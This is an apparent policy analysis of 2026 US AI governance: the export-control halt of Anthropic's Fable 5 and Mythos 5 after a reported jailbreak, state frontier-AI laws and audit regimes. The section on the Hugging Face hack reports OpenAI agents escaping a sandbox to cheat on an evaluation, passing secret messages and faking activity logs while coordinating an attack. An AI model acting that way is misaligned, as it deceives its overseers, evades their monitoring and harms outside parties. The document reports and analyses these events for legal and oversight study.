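Nearly every "shall" in the June 2 order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), applies to officials. Within 60 days, several agencies had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models met it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order said that nothing in this part authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

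Trump had planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying it could get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to reveal the risks.

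The order also left intact "the authority granted by law" to each department. A developer could decline a review, but a department could still use any older power it had against the same model.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

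Researchers at Amazon soon reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted after about 24 hours of hurried discussion, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

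A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Officials gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the main instruction that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

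The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

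Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

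### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls usually work through published lists. A company looks up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the system. An "is informed" letter lets BIS skip the list and tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular transaction. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling.

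Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

One is a permissive rule about military intelligence, under which BIS "may inform" a company that it needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran, will use the product. The June letter went much further and covered foreigners of every nationality, so even a Canadian bank employee in Toronto lost access to Fable under this rule.

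The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, uses "shall". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Secretary "shall establish appropriate controls" on emerging technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. That process must include public notice and comment. The Secretary can impose interim controls by informing a person that they need a license, but the text appears to allow this only for technology that the process has already identified.

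This duty leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion. The Secretary "may" choose the level of control, subject to a minimum requirement for countries under a US embargo. The Secretary need not require a license when a company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers. Fable 5 arguably fits that description, so Commerce could have chosen not to require a license for it even if the interagency process had identified the technology.

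Officials had also been slow to perform the duty. According to a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a congressional advisory commission criticized Commerce for failing to draw up the lists of technologies that the 2018 law required. The department had asked for public comments in January 2019 and August 2020 but had gone no further. After neglecting this obligation for years, Commerce used the same statute to restrict the two models within about a day of a warning.

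The procedure gave Anthropic few of the protections that a company would get under the emergency-order procedure proposed in Congress.

| Safeguard | What export-control law provided | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public comment before officials identify an emerging technology; none before an "is informed" letter | Anthropic had less than 90 minutes |
| Finding | An unacceptable military-intelligence risk, or an interagency identification | The letter cited the legal provisions but gave no facts |
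| Hearing | None required before the letter took effect | Anthropic met officials after the shutdown |
| Clock | None | The restriction applied "until further notice" |
| Review | An appeal within Commerce; no ordinary court review | A customer sued |
| Exit | Commerce decides | Commerce released one model in part, then withdrew the controls |

The U.S. Code exempts export controls from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on hearings and court review. Under Part 756 of BIS's regulations, a person directly harmed by a BIS action can appeal to the Under Secretary, with some exceptions. The Under Secretary reports to Lutnick, who signed the letter, so granting an appeal would have meant overruling a superior.

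Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Courts have sometimes heard such claims even when the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. But Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave a judge less reason to rule on the claim.

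### Whether using a model is an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably count as an export. But an ordinary user of Fable 5 only sends prompts and receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

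Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that exchange a release of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power.

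The government can reasonably reply that foreign laboratories can question an American model a huge number of times and train their own on its answers, a method called distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. Rozenshtein also points out that the rules define technology so broadly that they might cover answers containing information necessary to build a controlled cyberweapon. This argument would support controls on particular dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

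Anthropic complied within hours, before anyone had settled these questions. A company facing criminal penalties has a strong reason to obey first and challenge the order later, so officials can use a legally doubtful power as quickly as a well-founded one.

### Why the government acted

On the day of the order, an administration official told Axios that another company's jailbreak claim had alarmed the government. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

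Rozenshtein summarizes a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By this account, the government imposed the export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the department had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, which is also part of Commerce.

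Kessler also said that no interagency review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. His answer explains why Commerce could send the letter alone, but it does not show that officials had ever identified the models as an emerging technology through the process in the 2018 law.

Anthropic described the episode very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought that if recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding became the general standard, it would stop nearly all new releases by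 frontier developers.

After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

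Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and the government has not published a competing one. If the results are right, the shutdown did little to stop an attacker from using this technique. Officials could still argue that the demonstration was only a first warning. The model behind Fable's safeguards had much greater hacking ability than the others, and another jailbreak might have given an attacker more of that ability.

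According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless CAISI reached it only after the order, or unless other officials gave more weight to the remaining danger.

### The suspicion of political leverage

The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated when Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos. Rozenshtein writes that from Anthropic's perspective the order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a "vindictive campaign". He also cites a report that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities.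 Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, though his argument for reform does not depend on it.

The terms of the settlement give the suspicion some support. Anthropic had to cooperate on protocols for future models, a condition unrelated to whether the reported jailbreak still worked on Fable. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The stated concerns also varied. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

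Some evidence also points away from a purely political motive. The warning came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic, and the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Officials also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, to limit a release. They could have had a real security concern about Anthropic's models and been readier to act on it because they disliked the company.

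Four House members, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who sponsored two of the rival AI bills, asked Lutnick for the information that would help settle this. Their letter of June 18, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained 12 questions. The members asked for the factual basis of the risk finding, whether unrestricted models had similar capabilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. A statute requiring a written finding would have made Commerce answer most of these questions when it issued the order.

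### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The company had shown the government the model in advance and limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reports. The restricted rollout lasted two weeks.

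Commerce did not need to send OpenAI a letter, because OpenAI had just seen a rival turn down a request to pause and then had seen that rival's two best models halted. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June 2 order. A permissive power can therefore influence developers even when officials don't use it, if they have used it recently enough to make the threat believable.

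The order required a framework by the start of August. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. By then, about 100 organizations had access to restricted models under unpublished criteria. The order allowed up to 30 days of review but did not specify when the review period began, what justified an extension, or what happened when the period ended.

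De Mooy accepts that the government should review frontier models and keep some of its tests classified. But export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes the same for AI, along with written reasons, an appeal, and release by default if the government doesn't finish its review in time. That default would protect developers from indefinite delay, though some models would again reach the market unreviewed.

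An accord in September kept participation formally optional. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

The argument is that a developer now needs the government's agreement in practice, although Congress has never required it and the June 2 order disclaimed any such requirement. Almost every major US developer has foreign customers or foreign employees, so a single letter could stop it from selling a new model. For those companies the arrangement works much like licensing, although refusing a review is not illegal, as selling an unlicensed drug would be. It also lacks the published standards, deadlines and appeals that a licensing statute would normally include.

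### What a duty might have changed

Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released the models. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, a much milder step, 22 days after its powers began. The June order disproves any general claim that officials won't use a discretionary power over AI against a valuable product in a competitive market.

They may not use such powers reliably, however. By July, the same bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. It had also not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen identified high-risk sectors, such as chipmaking equipment. BIS held back in those areas while it took the most drastic step in US AI policy. A developer would have had trouble predicting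 either the restraint or the drastic step from the wording of the bureau's powers.

Selective use also makes a halt less effective. Suppose five companies sell models that can all produce the same dangerous code, and the government halts only one company's model. Attackers can still use the other four, so the halt removes little of the danger. It also costs the halted company a lot of business, because its customers move to its rivals.

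A mandatory trigger could have produced a different result, depending mostly on its condition. A duty to halt any model with a confirmed jailbreak would still have stopped Fable 5. It would probably have stopped every competing model too, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so officials would soon have looked for reasons not to confirm jailbreaks.

A better condition would be that the jailbreak gives attackers a serious capability they could not get from other available tools. Under that condition, Fable would have stayed on sale if Anthropic's evidence is correct, but might not have if Sacks's account of a working cyberweapon is correct. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how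 easy they are to find. A statute could use similar criteria, although Congress would have to consider that the companies drafting them are also the ones that would face a halt.

Rasser proposes a duty to review the evidence instead of a duty to halt. A new agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then impose a temporary restriction suited to the danger. It would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency might require only a patch and closer monitoring.

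If Amazon's warning had started that clock on June 11, the first review would have ended by June 14. An agency that agreed with Anthropic could have left Fable running while the company built its new classifier. But if the agency considered the threat serious, a restriction could have lasted into mid-July, two weeks longer than the actual restriction. The process would also need qualified staff, and Rasser puts CAISI's current staff at roughly 30.

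Replacing "may" with "shall" would not guarantee equal treatment either. In June, Amazon's choice of which model to test and whom to call largely determined which company the government examined. A duty to act on every such report would give companies even more influence over their rivals' releases. Congress could reduce that influence by requiring the government to test a reported technique on comparable models before restricting any one of them, or soon afterward in an emergency. Anthropic ran such a comparison on at least eight models in under three weeks.

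That requirement would protect a developer that had fallen out with the government and prevent officials from quietly sparing one they liked. Under current law, if Amazon's researchers found a worse flaw in the model of a company on good terms with the White House, Commerce could decide not to send a letter without telling anyone why.

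## State AI laws and mandatory audits

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, but none lets a state official halt a model the way the Commerce Department did in June 2026. The laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Officials must read some of those reports and may sue over certain violations. Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028.

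### What developers must do and officials may do

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. All three laws cover "frontier developers", using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the FRONTIER Act, and place further duties on "large" ones, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

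A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. It can publish the report and release the model at the same time, so people outside the company may have no time to read the report before the public gets the model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

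| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | Final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident threatens life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
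| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the statute.

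The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that hasn't decided whether an event qualifies can argue that the period has not begun. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours can also begin once the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The Illinois law uses the same test. Under that test, a company can still dispute what was reasonable, but it cannot delay the deadline simply by putting off its own conclusion.

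Officials in all three states "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public, the same split as in the FRONTIER Act. None of the laws sets a deadline for the review or requires any action after it. The officials may pass a report to other parts of government.

California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way to receive the summaries of internal risks and keep them secure, but no official in the state has to read them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the filings could become a formality unless the office analyzes them and shares what it learns. A California developer can also replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one of its own, while developers in New York and Illinois need the state's agreement.

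Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53, and nothing in the law requires the attorney general to do so, even though it provides that a developer that breaks the law "shall be subject to a civil penalty". New York's law uses "may" for suing. Citizens can't bring the case in any of the three states. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 17 and a half hours.

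The laws also give developers considerable freedom to change their commitments. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's policy is stricter, requiring publication by the day the change takes effect.

Supporters consider this light touch a sensible first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. According to the paper, SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside assessment and get fuller information about serious incidents.

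Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, but its special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers others.

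### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

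The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. It had no duty under SB 53 to open a case or answer the complaint.

The dispute depended on how to read a sentence that OpenAI had written. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own framework, and any ambiguity in the framework would make that harder. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, whether or not OpenAI's sentence was vague on purpose. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court foresaw the same incentive for agencies.

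### The Hugging Face hack

A much more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to Mission Local's summary of a METR report, the AI agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

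On August 10, state legislators held a hearing on the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reported that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

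- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. SB 53 defines such a risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same $1 billion threshold for property damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behavior.

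OpenAI lost control of its models, but the third category requires a casualty, and none has been reported. The fourth category comes closest, because faking activity logs looks like an attempt to deceive the people monitoring the models. The models were taking a security test at the time, but OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it had designed the test to make them falsify logs.

The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that the models were trying to get test answers and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Someone who favored reporting could reply that the legal test is risk, and that hundreds of agents had just coordinated an attack on a real company without human direction. The second argument seems at least as good, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk materially increased.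 The Institute for Law & AI thought OpenAI arguably did not have to report under the state laws, but noted that crucial facts were not yet public.

New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied if the hack fell outside that list. New York's office may adopt rules that require additional reporting, which could cover some of the incidents left out, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

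California would have learned little from a report. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI's voluntary public disclosure probably contained more than that. The Office of Emergency Services would have had to review the report but would not have had to act on it.

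In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its change of position is consistent with the argument about competition, since an amendment would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

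*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no injury occurred. The Hugging Face hack would have fitted that definition more easily, though someone would still have had to judge whether it increased the risk.

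Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told the state anything in private. It might have described the hack in a summary of risks from internal use, but California's public-records law exempts both those summaries and incident reports. The attorney general could also investigate whether OpenAI followed its own framework during the test. Failing to follow it would be a separate violation from failing to report. Such an investigation could go on for months before the public heard of it.

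Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined figures for the incidents it has reviewed. If the office maintains its view that the hack was not reportable, the figures could leave out the best-known AI safety incident of 2026. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

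### New York City's audits of hiring tools

An audit requirement can fail if nobody has to check that the audit took place, or if nobody has to respond when the auditor finds a fault. New York City has had both problems with Local Law 144, one of the first laws anywhere to require audits of automated decision tools.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool on them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, relying mainly on complaints.

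*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18 of them, fewer than 5%. The students found notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have used tools the law did not cover. The law applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, a phrase the city defined narrowly. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies and does not have to tell anyone if it concludes that the tool does not. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

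This also makes the law hard to enforce through complaints. A rejected applicant usually learns about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so if the employer skips both the audit and the notice, the applicant usually won't know there is anything to complain about.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the department's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. From July 2023 to June 2025, the department received two complaints about automated hiring tools. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them, so a person who wanted to complain might well have given up.

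The department had also reviewed 32 companies' compliance and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of possible noncompliance. This is more damaging than the lack of complaints, because the department had examined these companies and still missed most of what the auditors found. However, the auditors did not establish that each instance was a violation, and 32 companies are a tiny fraction of the city's employers.

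The comptroller recommended that the department handle complaints better and enforce the law more actively, and the department largely accepted these recommendations. The student survey dates from the law's first year, so employers' behavior may have changed since.

Higher fines would do little to encourage audits while the chance of detection stays this low. The city can charge up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 250 days could owe as much as $374,000. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would buy one when it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 5%. With two complaints in two years, few employers would have thought the chance was close to 5%.

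Local Law 144 also requires little after an audit finds bias. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Someone could use the published ratio as evidence in a suit under ordinary discrimination law, which gives an employer with a bad result another reason to decide that its tool was never covered by Local Law 144.

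### Inspecting the auditors of public companies

American law also provides for checks on the firms that audit company accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board must inspect an accounting firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The Board may adjust this schedule by rule.

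A calendar date triggers the duty to inspect, whether or not anyone has complained or an official has found the firm suspicious. Inspectors still have discretion over which of the firm's audits to examine, and can concentrate on the riskiest ones.

Sarbanes-Oxley also gives firms a reason to fix some of the faults that inspectors find. If inspectors criticize a firm's quality control system, the Board keeps that part of its report confidential for 12 months, and can publish it after that only if the firm hasn't corrected the problem to the Board's satisfaction in that time. A firm that ignores the inspectors therefore risks embarrassment in front of its clients, even if no one prosecutes it. The Board may also open an investigation and discipline the firm.

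Inspections have not made bad audits rare. The Board's staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those it reviewed in 2024. Inspectors tend to pick audits that are more likely to have problems, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Still, the figures show that professional auditors often fall short even in a field with agreed standards and a century of practice, both of which AI auditing lacks.

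*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the Board could inspect with similar ones that it could not. Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States, which brings their auditors at home under the Board's authority, but some governments kept its inspectors out.

Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors who were not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference. But these are indirect measures of audit quality, and countries that refused the inspectors may have differed in other ways that changed over the same years.

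China was the most important country to refuse access, and Congress responded with a mandatory trigger. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to ban trading in a company's shares if the Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In 2021 the Board formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2022 the Chinese authorities agreed to let the inspectors in, and that December the Board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

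The Board's inspections were thorough enough to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits covered by its first two reports, published in May 2023. Its access to these audits is good evidence that a credible duty can change behavior before anyone has to carry it out, as the flood-plain argument predicts. But the condition was unusually easy to verify, because the inspectors knew whether they had received the files they asked for. An official would find it much harder to decide whether an AI model poses a catastrophic risk.

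The best evidence of a measured effect on auditors' honesty comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The researchers randomly selected some of the plants for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

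Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. Under the old system, they had tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Plants under the new system also went on to cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the 80% reduction in false reports cannot be attributed to the repeat measurements alone. Independent assignment and payment probably contributed too.

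### The Illinois audits from 2028

Illinois law lets large AI developers choose their own auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to hire a third party each year to check whether they have met the act's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

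These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to please the developer. The ban on a "financial interest" also might not stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. Arthur Andersen did this at Enron, where its consulting fees in 2000 were larger than its audit fee. Illinois has no counterpart to the accounting board. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state has no system for licensing or overseeing the auditors, unlike the federal proposal for licensed verification organizations.

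The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law and the developer's explanation for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and name the people who did the work. The lead auditor must sign the report.

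A developer with a weak framework could still pass the audit, because the auditor measures its conduct mostly against the developer's own promises. The audit also does not cover the act's section on incident reporting. An auditor who found an unreported incident might mention it, but the act does not require auditors to look for one.

Missing audits will be much easier to spot in Illinois than in New York City, because few companies have trained a model above the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. From January 2027, these companies must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and renew it every year. The agency must publish a list of filers. Once the audits begin, a journalist could check the listed companies' websites for them in an afternoon.

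No official has to make that comparison, however. The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, but one that hired an auditor in December 2028 could say for much of 2029 that the work was still under way.

The agency could fix much of this without a new law. It decides what the yearly disclosure statement must contain, so it could require the auditor's name and the date of the last completed report. If a company left those lines blank, an official processing the form would see it without having to start an investigation.

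The penalty for skipping an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A thorough audit of a frontier developer could easily cost more than $1 million, so the first fine might be cheaper than complying. Large companies care about their reputations and would probably not skip the audit openly. They might find it easier to buy a cheap, shallow audit, which would satisfy the act if the auditor followed "generally accepted auditing standards". Frontier AI does not yet have a settled set of such standards.

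The developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the agency and the attorney general, but even if the report is critical, neither has to read it, reply or follow up. The developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations either. If the auditor found that the developer had released a model without the tests its framework required, the attorney general would have strong evidence of a violation and could seek a penalty, but wouldn't have to.

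Even an official who wanted to act could have trouble getting the unredacted report. The act gives the agency and the attorney general access to the report on request, but "with redactions", which the developer makes on grounds such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The act also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to hold some, but they did not clearly say how officials would get them.

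Illinois lawmakers could borrow the accounting board's 12-month rule. A developer would have a year to correct each material failure its auditor identified. The attorney general would then have to publish a list of the failures still uncorrected, leaving out details that would help an attacker, but could still decide whether to sue. A year may be too long when developers replace their best models every few months, so a limit of 60 or 90 days would make more sense for serious failures.

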